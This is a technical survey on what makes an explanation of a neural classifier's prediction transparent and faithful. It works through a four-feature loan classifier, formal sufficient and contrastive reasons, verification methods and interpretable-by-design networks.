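# What counts as a transparent explanation of a neural classifier's prediction

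## What there is to explain, and what an explanation can claim

A neural classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a scan, a film review or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of classes. The rule it follows consists of numbers inside the program, often millions of them. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them until the program's answers fit a collection of past examples. Hospitals have used such programs to grade mammograms, and lenders have begun to use them in deciding who gets credit.

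No single line of code contains the reason for the program's answer, so a patient or an applicant who asks for the reason cannot be shown one. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as a list of the inputs that mattered, a proof that certain inputs determined the answer, or a simpler program that mostly gives the same answers. They have not agreed on what would make any of these a good explanation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called some models interpretable and others not without defining the word, and that the reasons for wanting interpretability differed between papers.

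### A classifier with four inputs

A classifier takes as input a list of numbers called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image or the entries in a credit file. The network sends these numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, likens functions of this kind to a simple tax system, with one rule below a threshold and another above it. Without a nonlinear function, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, and the effect of one feature could never depend on the value of another. The last layer produces a number for each class, or one number when there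 are two classes. This number is the classifier score, and the prediction comes from comparing it with a threshold or with the scores of the other classes.

The running example is a loan classifier, adapted from a case that Shanklin, Němeček and Biega give in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). Each applicant has four features, and each feature is 1 for yes or 0 for no: a short credit history (H), high use of the credit available on existing cards (U), a past delinquency, meaning a failure to pay on time (D), and recent credit inquiries (Q). The score is the log-odds of default, that is, the logarithm of the predicted probability of default divided by the predicted probability of repayment. H and U raise the log-odds by 4 when they occur together and have no effect apart. D raises it by 3 and Q by 2.5, whatever else is in the file. One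 ReLU unit is enough to build this:

s = 4·ReLU(H + U − 1) + 3D + 2.5Q − 5

The lender refuses the loan when s is above 0, that is, when the predicted probability of default is above one half. Shanklin and colleagues give only the sizes of the effects. This report adds the ReLU unit, the constant −5 and the threshold at 0 to turn those effects into a complete classifier.

Take an applicant who has all four features. The ReLU unit receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and returns 1, which is multiplied by the weight of 4. Adding 3 and 2.5 and subtracting 5 gives s = 4.5, a predicted default probability of about 99 per cent, and the lender refuses. (The unit receives 0 for someone with only one of H and U, and −1 for someone with neither. It returns 0 in both cases.) No one trained this network and no lender would use it, but only sixteen different applicants are possible, so a reader can check by hand whether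 an explanation of the refusal is true.

### Whether a printout is an explanation

The sum that led to 4.5 is a complete record of how the network got from the application to the refusal. Every network has such a record. Søgaard observes that the steps in a large network are just as explicit, and that someone could in principle print them all. The printout would be exact and complete, but nearly useless to most people who ask for an explanation. Philosophers disagree about how to describe this situation.

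Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that a full printout of a network's computation already explains its prediction. Their example is an 18-layer classifier that sorts mammograms into four grades of breast density and that agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time when a hospital used it. On an account that goes back to Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim in the 1940s, explaining an event means deducing it from premises that include at least one law. For a mammogram, the classification can be deduced from the pixel values, the network's layout, all its weights and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class. More weights make the deduction longer and more tedious, but not invalid. Erasmus and colleagues argue the same for explanations by statistical law, by causal process and by mechanism, and conclude that complexity never makes a phenomenon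 less explainable. It does make the phenomenon harder to understand, because understanding depends on the reader as well as on the explanation.

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, replies that they left out an account on which complexity does matter. For the philosopher Philip Kitcher, a set of arguments explains to the extent that it derives many kinds of fact from few kinds of premise, as Newton's laws do for planets, tides and projectiles. The mammogram classifier derives one narrow kind of conclusion from an enormous number of weights, so it is not explainable in Kitcher's sense. Prasetya concludes only that the useful question is in what sense a network is explainable. That seems right, but the loan classifier also lacks breadth, since it yields only loan decisions, and nobody would call it opaque. If Kitcher's account identifies what is wrong with large networks, it must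 be that they need too many premises.

Søgaard also attributes inference-opacity to size. A network is inference-opaque when an expert who inspects it cannot say why, in general, it gives the outputs it does. He separates this from training-opacity, where the expert cannot say how the training data produced the weights. He starts from models that most people regard as transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of tests), adds one typical property of neural networks at a time, and asks whether the result has become opaque. A tree with a million nested tests is opaque, but nonlinearity alone does not make a model opaque. Søgaard chains two ReLU-like steps and gets a function that returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above 30, which a reader can follow with a little effort. Hidden units with no agreed meaning do not make a small model opaque either, since people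 cope well enough with compound quantities such as momentum. Training-opacity comes instead from updating the weights on small batches of data in random order, and even a network with two weights can have it if nobody recorded the order. Søgaard concedes that he cannot prove size is the only source of inference-opacity, and his test relies on judgements about what people can follow. Still, he found no example in the literature of a model that was both small and inference-opaque.

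*Deep opacity and AI* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the outcome of a network "cannot really be explained", on the ground that the programmer does not know how the learned patterns came about, but under Søgaard's distinction this is training-opacity. He imagines two identical networks, one produced by training and the other by a random draw that happened to give the same weights. Whatever a reader can say about the first network's predictions also holds for the second's, so ignorance of the history cannot be what makes the predictions unreadable. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) draws nearly the same distinction, between prediction opacity and learning opacity, and suggests that the complexity of the learning process may be a major cause of learning opacity.

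In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik treats opacity as relative to a person rather than as a property of the network itself. A system is opaque to someone who doesn't know the elements that would explain its behaviour, and which elements those are depends on what that person has to do. Knowing the weights is usually not enough, since engineers have all of them and are often the first to ask for something more illuminating. For many purposes, it is also unnecessary. Zednik gives the example of a system that assesses loan risk. The clerk who enters the data needs to know the format for a date of birth. The officer who makes the decision needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk, and the applicant wants to know which factors led to it. An examiner needs to find out whether the system has come to associate a foreign birthplace with risk. Only the developer needs the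 internal variables, because only she has to change them. Most of the others need to know how the inputs and outputs relate to facts about people and loans, and they may never have to look inside the network.

These positions are closer than they look, since everyone accepts that the printout exists and is exact. Erasmus and colleagues call it an explanation that people may fail to understand. Søgaard similarly says that an account of a human decision in terms of billions of neurons is an explanation, but not a useful one. Zednik's version is probably the most helpful for comparing methods, because it requires whoever offers an explanation to say who wants it and for what purpose. It also fits Rudin's distinction in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) between two kinds of black box, a function too complicated for anyone to comprehend and a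 trade secret. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy but doesn't make the function any simpler.

### What the applicant might be asking

If the refused applicant asks why, she may want to know which of the four entries in her file counted against her and by how much, or whether some of them were enough for a refusal whatever the others had been. If she plans to reapply, she is more likely to want to know what would have to change for the lender to approve her. The developer who asks why she was refused wants to know how the network computed 4.5, and for him a large part of the answer is that the network has a unit that responds only to H and U together. Her lawyer may want to know whether the refusal was right.

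These questions are easy to confuse, particularly what was enough for a result and what would have made a difference to it. If a car has two faults and either one means a failed inspection, each fault was enough for the failure, but repairing just one would not have changed the result. Shanklin and colleagues mention a similar credit penalty, which applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, replacing one leaves the penalty in place, so a method that replaces factors one at a time attributes the penalty to neither.

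Readers cannot tell from an explanation's form which question it answers. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a highlighted set of features can mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they suffice for it. A list of numbers, one per feature, may predict how the score would change if the features changed, rank the features, or only identify the top few. The same list can be true on one reading and false on another. The person asking usually has a narrower question in mind than the form conveys. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, draw on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that why-questions call for contrastive and selective explanations. A refused loan applicant typically wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and she wants a few causes, not all of them.

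Facts about the network alone cannot settle whether its prediction was right. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others. This matched the records, because asthmatic patients had received more aggressive treatment. The explanation "asthma lowered the predicted risk" would have been true of the model and consistent with the data, but a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have put asthmatic patients in danger. Rudin points out more generally that an explanation of how a model works is not an explanation of how the world works, though the wording often hides the difference. "People who have missed payments are more likely to default" sounds like a finding about borrowers even when it only describes how a model uses the entry for missed payments. *Explainability Through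 Systematicity* calls this gap rational opacity, which concerns how the output was derived and why anyone should accept it, and distinguishes it from the network's mechanical obscurity.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a model's prediction can be false and still convince everyone who hears it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue for separating faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Their example is a component trained on human-written justifications to produce a short justification for each prediction. Its text tends to sound right because it imitates text that people found right, but nothing guarantees that it reflects the computation behind the prediction. They think explanations that are plausible but unfaithful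 may be the worst kind. A judge who sees such an explanation for a forecast that a defendant will reoffend may base a legal decision on considerations that played no part in the forecast.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), a companion paper by the same two authors, defines a plausible explanation as one that is convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation is faithful, and treats pursuing plausibility as an ethical issue. The worry has grown with language models, which produce fluent explanations of their own answers on request. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these explanations can hide spurious correlations and unsupported uses of evidence.

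People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although every highlight was arbitrary.

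The phrase "reasoning process" could refer to how a model behaves or to how it computes. Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness by the model's behaviour for a particular input, which in practice means the scores it returns for that input and for others chosen for comparison. But two models can behave identically and compute their scores differently. A table that lists the sixteen possible applicants and their scores would behave exactly like the loan classifier, but it has no unit that combines H with U. An explanation that cited such a unit would be true of the network and false of the table, while one that identified only the features the score depends on would be true of both. From here on, faithfulness means the extent to which an explanation is true of the model's behaviour or of its computation. Evidence that an explanation is true of the behaviour is not automatically evidence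 that it is true of the computation. Even for behaviour alone, researchers have devised several numerical tests, and these can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation. They argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so some input will expose a mismatch. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs. Their argument is persuasive for explanations meant to stand in for the whole computation, but much less so for explanations that make a small claim. For example, "Changing D from 0 to 1 never lowers the score" leaves out nearly everything about the loan classifier, but it is exactly true. An explanation can omit most of the computation without being wrong, so how much it claims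 matters as much as how closely it tracks the network.

### Three senses of transparency

Faithfulness is a property of explanations, but Lipton uses "transparency" for a property of models. A model is transparent if people have some understanding of how it works. He contrasts transparency with post-hoc explanation, which is computed for a trained network without changing it, and which may be informative even if it doesn't show how the network works. He divides transparency into three kinds.

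A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human limits are narrow enough for the idea to be usable. By this standard, a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though trees and rules are usually considered more readable. A tree makes each prediction along a single path from top to bottom, so a person may be able to trace one prediction through a tree that is far too large to understand as a whole.

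Decomposability requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, though a person need not understand the whole model at once. This rules out models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily processed. Even a part that seems easy to interpret can be misread. In a weighted-sum model that predicts flu, for example, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

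The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the procedure that trained the model. For a weighted sum, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution. For deep networks, Lipton noted in 2016, nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem. Later writers have changed the meaning, but Lipton's is more useful. Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, apply the term to the procedure by which the model generates its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which credits the scheme to Lipton among others, requires the mathematical process from input to output to be fully open to scrutiny. By that definition, any network with published weights ought to qualify, since the weights specify that process. Belle and Papantonis still exclude networks with several layers, partly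 because training can only approximate its objective, which was Lipton's original concern.

Researchers call a network interpretable by design when its builders meant people to read its own parts as the explanation, which usually amounts to claiming that the network is decomposable. Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating the label as a claim that needs testing. Several research groups had treated attention weights, the numbers a language network uses to weight the words of its input, as explanations of this kind, but later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

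The loan classifier is simulatable, since a person can work through it by hand in under a minute. It is also decomposable, since even its one hidden unit has a plain meaning, which is a short history combined with high card use. Algorithmic transparency does not apply, because the weights did not come from training. But the applicant who works out her score of 4.5 by hand has answered only the developer's question. To learn which entries were enough for the refusal, or which changes would have reversed it, she would have to work out the scores of other applicants.

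## Reasons proved sufficient for the prediction

The applicant can find out which entries were enough for the refusal by fixing some of them and recalculating the score for every combination of the others. Suppose she fixes D and Q at 1 and lets H and U vary. The score is 4.5 for an applicant with both H and U, and 0.5 for the other three. The lender refuses all four, so a past delinquency and recent inquiries together are enough for a refusal, whatever else is in the file. This kind of explanation consists of a constraint on the input and a proof that every input satisfying it gets the same class.

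### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Write f for the classifier, x for the input and S for a set of features. Following the definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026), by Bassan, Huang and Katz, S is sufficient if, for every possible input z,

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x)

where (x_S; z_rest) is the input that takes the features in S from x and all other features from z. The complete set of features always passes this test, and nobody learns anything from it. A sufficient reason is therefore a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped. The idea has had several names. Zhang and Darwiche (2026), in *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers*, trace it from "PI-explanations", after the prime implicants of logic, to "abductive explanations" and "sufficient reasons".

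The applicant's refusal has three sufficient reasons. The lowest possible score is 0.5 with {D, Q} fixed, 2 with {H, U, D} fixed, and 1.5 with {H, U, Q} fixed. If any member is dropped from any of these sets, the score can fall below zero. For example, it can reach −2 with only D fixed and −1 with only H and U fixed. The set {D, Q} has the fewest members, but the other two are also sufficient reasons because each of their members is needed. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) calls sets like these subset-minimal and reserves "cardinally-minimal" for a set with the fewest members of all. Finding a cardinally-minimal set is much harder than finding a subset-minimal one.

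An applicant who wants to know what would have changed the prediction needs a contrastive reason. This is a set S for which some input z gives f(z_S; x_rest) ≠ f(x), where no smaller set inside S also works. No single change helps this applicant, since removing H or U still leaves 0.5, and removing D or Q leaves more than 0.5. She needs two changes, and five pairs work: {D, Q}, {D, H}, {D, U}, {Q, H} and {Q, U}. The pair {H, U} does not work because D and Q are enough for a refusal on their own.

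Every contrastive reason shares a feature with every sufficient reason. Otherwise, the applicant could reverse the decision without changing any feature in some sufficient reason, which is impossible if those features force the refusal. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares a member with every set in the collection. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves the stronger result that the contrastive reasons are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, and vice versa. In the loan case, a set that hits {D, Q} must contain D or Q. If it contains D, it also hits {H, U, D} and needs only one of H, U and Q to hit {H, U, Q}. Starting from Q works the same way, and together the two cases give the list of five pairs.

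Anyone with a complete list of a prediction's sufficient reasons can calculate its contrastive explanations without consulting the network again, and vice versa. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) uses this relationship to find the smallest sufficient reasons, because collecting contrastive examples and computing a hitting set is often faster than searching directly. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) also states that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some contrastive explanation, so both kinds give the same set of relevant features.

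### The deletion algorithm

Most methods find a sufficient reason by starting with every feature fixed and freeing them one at a time. After each step a verifier, a program that either proves a property for all inputs in a region or returns a counterexample, checks whether the class is still forced. If it is, the feature stays free. Otherwise the algorithm fixes it again and moves on. For the applicant, taking the features in the order H, U, D, Q:

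| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | U, D, Q | 0.5 | H stays free |
| U | D, Q | 0.5 | U stays free |
| D | Q | −2.5 | fix D again |
| Q | D | −2 | fix Q again |

The result is {D, Q}. One pass is enough because a feature that was needed when more of the others were fixed is still needed when fewer are.

The order in which features are tried determines which reason results. In this example, it depends only on the first feature: starting with H or U gives {D, Q}, starting with D gives {H, U, Q}, and starting with Q gives {H, U, D}. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) starts with the features to which the network is least sensitive, since these are the most likely to be removable and so to leave a short reason. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it works poorly on the loan classifier. Removing Q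 lowers the applicant's score by 2.5, less than removing any other feature, so the rule frees Q first and ends with three features when two would have been enough.

### Inputs that cannot occur

The proofs so far cover all sixteen combinations of features, including any that no real applicant has. Suppose that lenders always make inquiries about a customer who falls behind, so that every delinquent applicant also has recent inquiries. Under this domain constraint, as researchers call it, D alone is a sufficient reason, because D implies Q and the score cannot fall below 0.5 when both are present. {H, U, Q} remains a reason, but {D, Q} and {H, U, D} now contain redundant features. The only remaining contrastive reasons are {D, Q}, {D, H} and {D, U}, since the applicant can no longer have a delinquency without inquiries.

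Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, worked out how to do this in general. They treat the classifier as undefined on impossible inputs and show that existing algorithms give the right answer if they count every impossible input as belonging to the class being explained. In logical terms, this means explaining "constraint implies classifier" instead of the classifier alone. Counting impossible inputs as belonging to the other class gives the longest reasons. On the loan classifier, it would reject {D} because of an impossible applicant, one with a delinquency and no inquiries. Gorji and Rubin prove that every reason found without the constraint contains one found with it, so adding the constraint never makes the shortest reason longer.

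Gorji and Rubin tried this on a decision tree trained on 6,945 patients with head injuries, which predicted the outcome correctly for 76% of the test cases. Each of seven age groups had its own yes-or-no feature, with the constraint that exactly one of the seven had to be true. For one patient, the tree's own path listed five conditions. Without the constraint, the sufficient reason had four conditions, two of which were that the patient was not in age group 6 and not in age group 7. With the constraint, there was also a three-condition reason that replaced those two with membership of age group 1. The shorter reason applies to fewer patients, because the longer one covers age groups 1 to 5. Gorji and Rubin report both because the theory gives no grounds for preferring a shorter reason to one that covers more patients.

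Constraints can also increase the number of sufficient reasons. In a second study, a decision tree classified noughts and crosses boards by whether X had won, and one winning board had 8 sufficient reasons. Ruling out squares that held both an X and an O raised the number to 11, and allowing only boards that legal play could produce raised it to 46. One of the 46 was that three particular squares were blank and a fourth held an O, which guarantees that X has won, but only because of the rules of the game.

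In the loan example, too, the network needs the 2.5 points from Q to refuse an applicant who lacks H or U, but {D} doesn't show this because the constraint implies Q. If the lender moves into a market where some delinquent applicants have no inquiries, {D} will no longer ensure a refusal, though {D, Q} still will. A reason that relies on a domain constraint should therefore be stated with that constraint.

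### How a solver checks a network

Checking sixteen applicants by hand is easy, but a network that reads a small image has hundreds of inputs, each with a continuous range. A verifier avoids trying them all by turning the network into a system of inequalities. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, describe a standard translation, which needs one extra variable z, equal to 0 or 1, for each ReLU unit. If y is the output of the loan classifier's only unit, the translation is

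y ≥ H + U − 1
y ≥ 0
y ≤ H + U − 1 + (1 − z)
y ≤ z

When z is 1, the first and third lines force y to equal H + U − 1. When z is 0, the second and fourth force y to be 0. To test {D, Q}, the verifier adds D = 1, Q = 1 and the condition for an approval, 4y + 3D + 2.5Q − 5 ≤ 0. This reduces to 4y + 0.5 ≤ 0, which requires y to be negative, but the second line rules that out. The contradiction proves that no approved applicant has both features. If the verifier fixes only D, the system has a solution, such as H = U = Q = 0 with a score of −2. Anyone can check this counterexample by running the network on it.

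Each additional ReLU unit adds another z, and in the worst case the solver has to consider both values of each. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The deletion algorithm has to solve one such verification problem per feature. Finding a sufficient reason with the fewest features is harder still. Bassan, Huang and Katz cite a proof that this is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks. Roughly, a program must search through the possible sets of features and, for each one, check whether every input that shares those feature values gets the same prediction, so even the ability to solve every NP problem instantly would not obviously make the search easy.

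Contrastive reasons are easier to establish, because one altered input is enough to show that changing a set of features can change the class. Finding the smallest contrastive reason is still NP-hard for neural networks. The gap between sufficient and contrastive reasons is wider for decision trees. Finding a tree's smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, whereas *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to list all the contrastive reasons in polynomial time. The shortest justification for a tree's prediction can therefore be hard to find even when the whole path to the prediction is visible. All these results concern the worst case, however. Researchers can compute smallest reasons efficiently for networks built as sums of functions of a few features each, a design described in the next section.

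### Images and small neighbourhoods

For images, the original definition is too strict. If half the pixels of a handwritten 3 are free to take any brightness, some combination of values may turn it into an 8, so nearly every pixel has to stay fixed. Researchers therefore limit how far the free pixels can move from their original values. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) calls such limits necessary for meaningful explanations of complex models. Each step of the deletion algorithm then becomes a robustness query, which verifiers were developed to answer by checking whether small changes to these pixels can change the class.

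The limit on how much the free pixels can change in brightness has a large effect on the size of the explanation. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues varied this limit for a network that classifies MNIST digits, which are 784-pixel images. Brightness in such experiments usually runs from 0 to 1. The average reason contained 59 pixels when the limit was 0.007, 153 when it was 0.010, and 219 when it was 0.012. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they had to cut the limit to 0.001 because the network was not very robust.

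These reasons are easy to overinterpret. For some traffic signs, the free pixels included the red circle around the sign, and Bassan and colleagues comment that the circle does not seem to be very important. The proof shows only that changing those pixels by up to 0.01 cannot change the class. The circle would still be red after such a change, and the network might give another answer if it were blue. A free pixel in the image experiments is therefore irrelevant in a much weaker sense than a free feature in the loan example, which can take any value without affecting the prediction.

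### Making the proofs faster

Most of the recent work aims to reduce the computation that verification takes without giving up the proof. Bassan and colleagues shrink the network by merging units that behave alike over the region in question and replacing their outputs with intervals wide enough to contain the true values. The reduced network returns a range of scores for each class. If the lowest score for the predicted class is higher than the highest score for every other class, the fixed features are sufficient for the original network too. If not, the method takes a counterexample from the reduced network and runs it through the original. If the counterexample holds there too, the feature being tested must stay fixed; otherwise the reduction was too coarse, so the method splits some of the merged units and tries again. It starts with 10% of the original units and adds 10% at each step.

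Gomes and colleagues keep the whole network but try simple arithmetic before calling the solver. With D and Q fixed at 1 and H and U between 0 and 1, the input to the loan classifier's ReLU unit lies between −1 and 1, its output between 0 and 1, and the score between 0.5 and 4.5, which proves the refusal. In larger networks the ranges come out too wide, because the arithmetic ignores that units share inputs. Their example adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂) to ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ between 0 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.5. The arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.7, but the first term is largest when x₂ is 0.5 and the second when x₂ is 0.2, so the true maximum is 1.4. Ranges too wide to prove the prediction still help the solver, since a unit whose input is certain to be positive or negative no longer needs its variable z.

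Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Slice and Explain*, get tighter ranges for the network's units by cutting a feature's range in half. A property holds on the whole range exactly when it holds on both halves, and within each half more units may be always on or always off. Each sliced feature doubles the number of pieces, so they slice at most three features.

| Method | Network | Time without it | Time with it |
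|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction and refinement | MNIST digits, hidden layers of 200 units | 208 s per image | 122 s per image |
| Abstraction and refinement | 43 kinds of traffic sign, two convolutional layers | 23,504 s per image | 10,235 s per image |
| Bound propagation | MNIST digits, six layers of 8 units | 9,171 s for 20 images | 2,513 s for 20 images |
| Bound propagation | MNIST digits, four layers of 8 units | 1,456 s for 20 images | 2,444 s for 20 images |
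| Domain slicing (three features) | heart disease, four hidden layers of 16 units | 3,318 s in total | 1,974 s in total |
| Domain slicing (three features) | hepatitis, four hidden layers of 16 units | 463 s in total | 626 s in total |

The experiments used different computers and tasks, so the times are comparable only within a row. The gains are real, but the networks are tiny by current standards, and on some of them the extra work takes more time than it saves. Explaining the prediction for a single traffic sign still takes nearly three hours. Speed also affects the explanation, because an algorithm that runs out of time leaves fixed some features that it might have freed. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, abstraction and refinement left an average of 204 pixels in the reason, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm.

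*FAME* (2026) also replaces exact values with ranges that contain them, and extends the approach to a ResNet, a deeper type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Its reasons may be longer than necessary, so it computes a bound on how far each is from a minimal one.

Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, change the form of the explanation. For a given input, every ReLU unit is either on or off. Their method can fix each unit in that state, which removes the case distinctions that slow the solver down, and then add the condition "these units stay as they are" to the explanation. For the applicant, the ReLU unit is on, so one valid explanation would be

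H + U > 1 and 4(H + U − 1) + 3D + 2.5Q > 5

With yes-or-no features, this means that H and U are both present, along with at least one of D and Q. The formula combines two of the three sufficient reasons in one statement, which no list of fixed features could do. It misses {D, Q}, because the unit is off for an applicant who has D and Q but only one of H and U.

Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 layers of 50 units and allowed between 5 and 15 minutes per explanation. An earlier method that encoded the network directly never finished beyond four layers. Fixing every unit was often the fastest option, though it ran out of time on some deeper image networks, where leaving a few well-chosen units unfixed worked better. Surprisingly, on heart-attack networks with one to four layers, the explanations from fixing every unit still covered all the inputs covered by the explanations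 from the full network. But the formulas can take up megabytes. Kolárik and colleagues reply that other software can turn one into a picture within seconds, for instance by showing how far each pixel could darken without changing the class. The proof still applies to the formula rather than to the picture the person sees.

### What the guarantee is worth

Bassan and colleagues compared their proved reasons with those of Anchors and SIS, two earlier methods that use sampling to look for a nearly sufficient set of features. Within the same small neighbourhoods, the sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and SIS did no better. The comparison is a little unfair, since neither method guarantees sufficiency, and Anchors takes about a second while the proofs take minutes or hours. Still, a user who assumed that a highlighted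 region was enough for the prediction would usually have been wrong.

The guarantee also has a technical gap. Kolárik and colleagues encode the network in exact real arithmetic, but computers round their results, so such a proof strictly applies to an idealised version of the network. They say that sound reasoning about rounded arithmetic is much harder. The gap hardly matters for an applicant whose lowest possible score is 0.5 above the threshold, but it could matter for one whose lowest possible score is within a rounding error of it.

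Length is a more serious problem for people. Nobody can take in 153 pixel values as a reason, though they may be able to view them as a picture. Gorji and Rubin acknowledge that reasons may become too large to understand. Domain constraints help only where somebody knows a useful one. Reasons can also be too narrow. If an applicant's income is 5,000, a sufficient reason that includes income covers only people who earn exactly that. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces the single value with a set of values that still guarantees the same class, and preserves the duality with contrastive reasons.

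When a prediction has several sufficient reasons, a lender can choose which one to report. A lender who would rather not discuss delinquencies can put D first in the deletion order and tell the applicant that her short history, high card use and recent inquiries were enough for a refusal. This explanation is true and proved, but it leaves out a feature that added 3 to her score. Reporting every sufficient reason would prevent this and is practical with four features, but a single noughts-and-crosses board can have 46 reasons, which is too many for a reader to take in. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) condenses the reasons into one number per feature, but the result is as open to misinterpretation as other feature attributions. For the loan, it may be better to fix the deletion order in advance, or to report the contrastive reasons as well, since D appears in three of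 those five pairs.

Many researchers think the definition is too strict, because a single odd input can disqualify a set of features that almost always determines the class. They replace "for every input" with a probability, so that a set S is sufficient to degree δ if an input drawn at random from those that agree with x on S gets the same class with probability at least δ. If each free feature is a fair coin toss, fixing D alone gives a refusal with probability 5/8, and fixing H and U gives one with probability 3/4. More realistic probabilities can also represent domain constraints that have exceptions. If 95% of delinquent applicants have recent inquiries, D alone leads to a refusal at least 95% of the time.

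This relaxation gives up certainty, and it also removes the justification for the deletion algorithm, because fixing another feature can now lower the probability. Suppose a second refused applicant has H, D and Q but not U, and δ is 0.6. Fixing D gives a refusal with probability 5/8, but fixing D and the absence of U gives only 1/2. If the algorithm tests the features in the order H, Q, D, U, it frees H, keeps Q and D because both are needed while U is fixed, and then frees U. It ends with {D, Q}, although D alone would have met the threshold. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that finding even a subset-minimal reason of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees, whereas the strict version takes polynomial time. They prove that this difficulty disappears, even for neural networks, if one averages over all the inputs in a fixed dataset. But the resulting explanation describes what the classifier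 relies on in general, and the applicant asked about her own refusal.

The probabilities are also usually estimated from a sample of past data, so a relaxed reason is least dependable for people who are rare in that sample. The strict definition protects those people. A probability of 95% is probably enough for a film recommendation, but someone who asks about a person's credit decision or a system's safety may be concerned mainly with the remaining 5%.

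No version of the proof shows whether the network relies on the right features. In the pneumonia case, a verifier could have given a valid proof that asthma and a few other entries were sufficient for a low predicted risk. The proof also doesn't answer the developer's question, because sufficient and contrastive reasons depend only on which class each input gets. They are therefore the same for the loan classifier and for a table of its sixteen scores.

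## Networks constrained so that their parts can be read

To show how a network computes its scores, researchers can constrain it during training so that the numbers inside it have a plain meaning. The domain constraints in the previous section described which inputs can occur. Constraints can also apply to a network's weights, its outputs or the values it passes between layers, and each choice explains something different.

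### A network made of patterns

Pinto and Paquette (2025), in *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, constrained the weights of a network that detects "gaming the system", where a student gets through exercises in a tutoring program by guessing or by extracting answers from its hints. The network's input is a clip of five consecutive actions. Earlier work with an expert had produced yes-or-no features for each action, such as whether the student reused an answer, and 13 patterns that indicate gaming. In one pattern, the student asks for help while searching for the last and most explicit hint, then enters an incorrect answer followed by a similar one that is also incorrect.

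The network has 2,048 filters. Each is a grid of weights covering three consecutive actions, and the network slides it along the clip and keeps the best match. In an ordinary network these weights could take any value, but Pinto and Paquette wanted each filter to read like one of the expert's patterns, so they added four penalties to the error that training minimises.

The first penalty adds up |W² − W| over all the weights. This is zero only when every weight is 0 or 1, so training pushes each weight towards "this feature doesn't matter" or "this feature must be present". The second grows when a filter requires many features of the same action, since long conditions are hard to read. The third is used because every action is exactly one of a help request, a correct attempt and an incorrect attempt. It counts the types that a filter requires at one step, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so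 it is zero for one type and positive for two. The fourth discourages impossible combinations. Some features occur only with help requests and others only with attempts, so a filter that required both at once could never match. This penalty is the smaller of the two groups' squared average weights, which is zero if all the weights in either group are 0.

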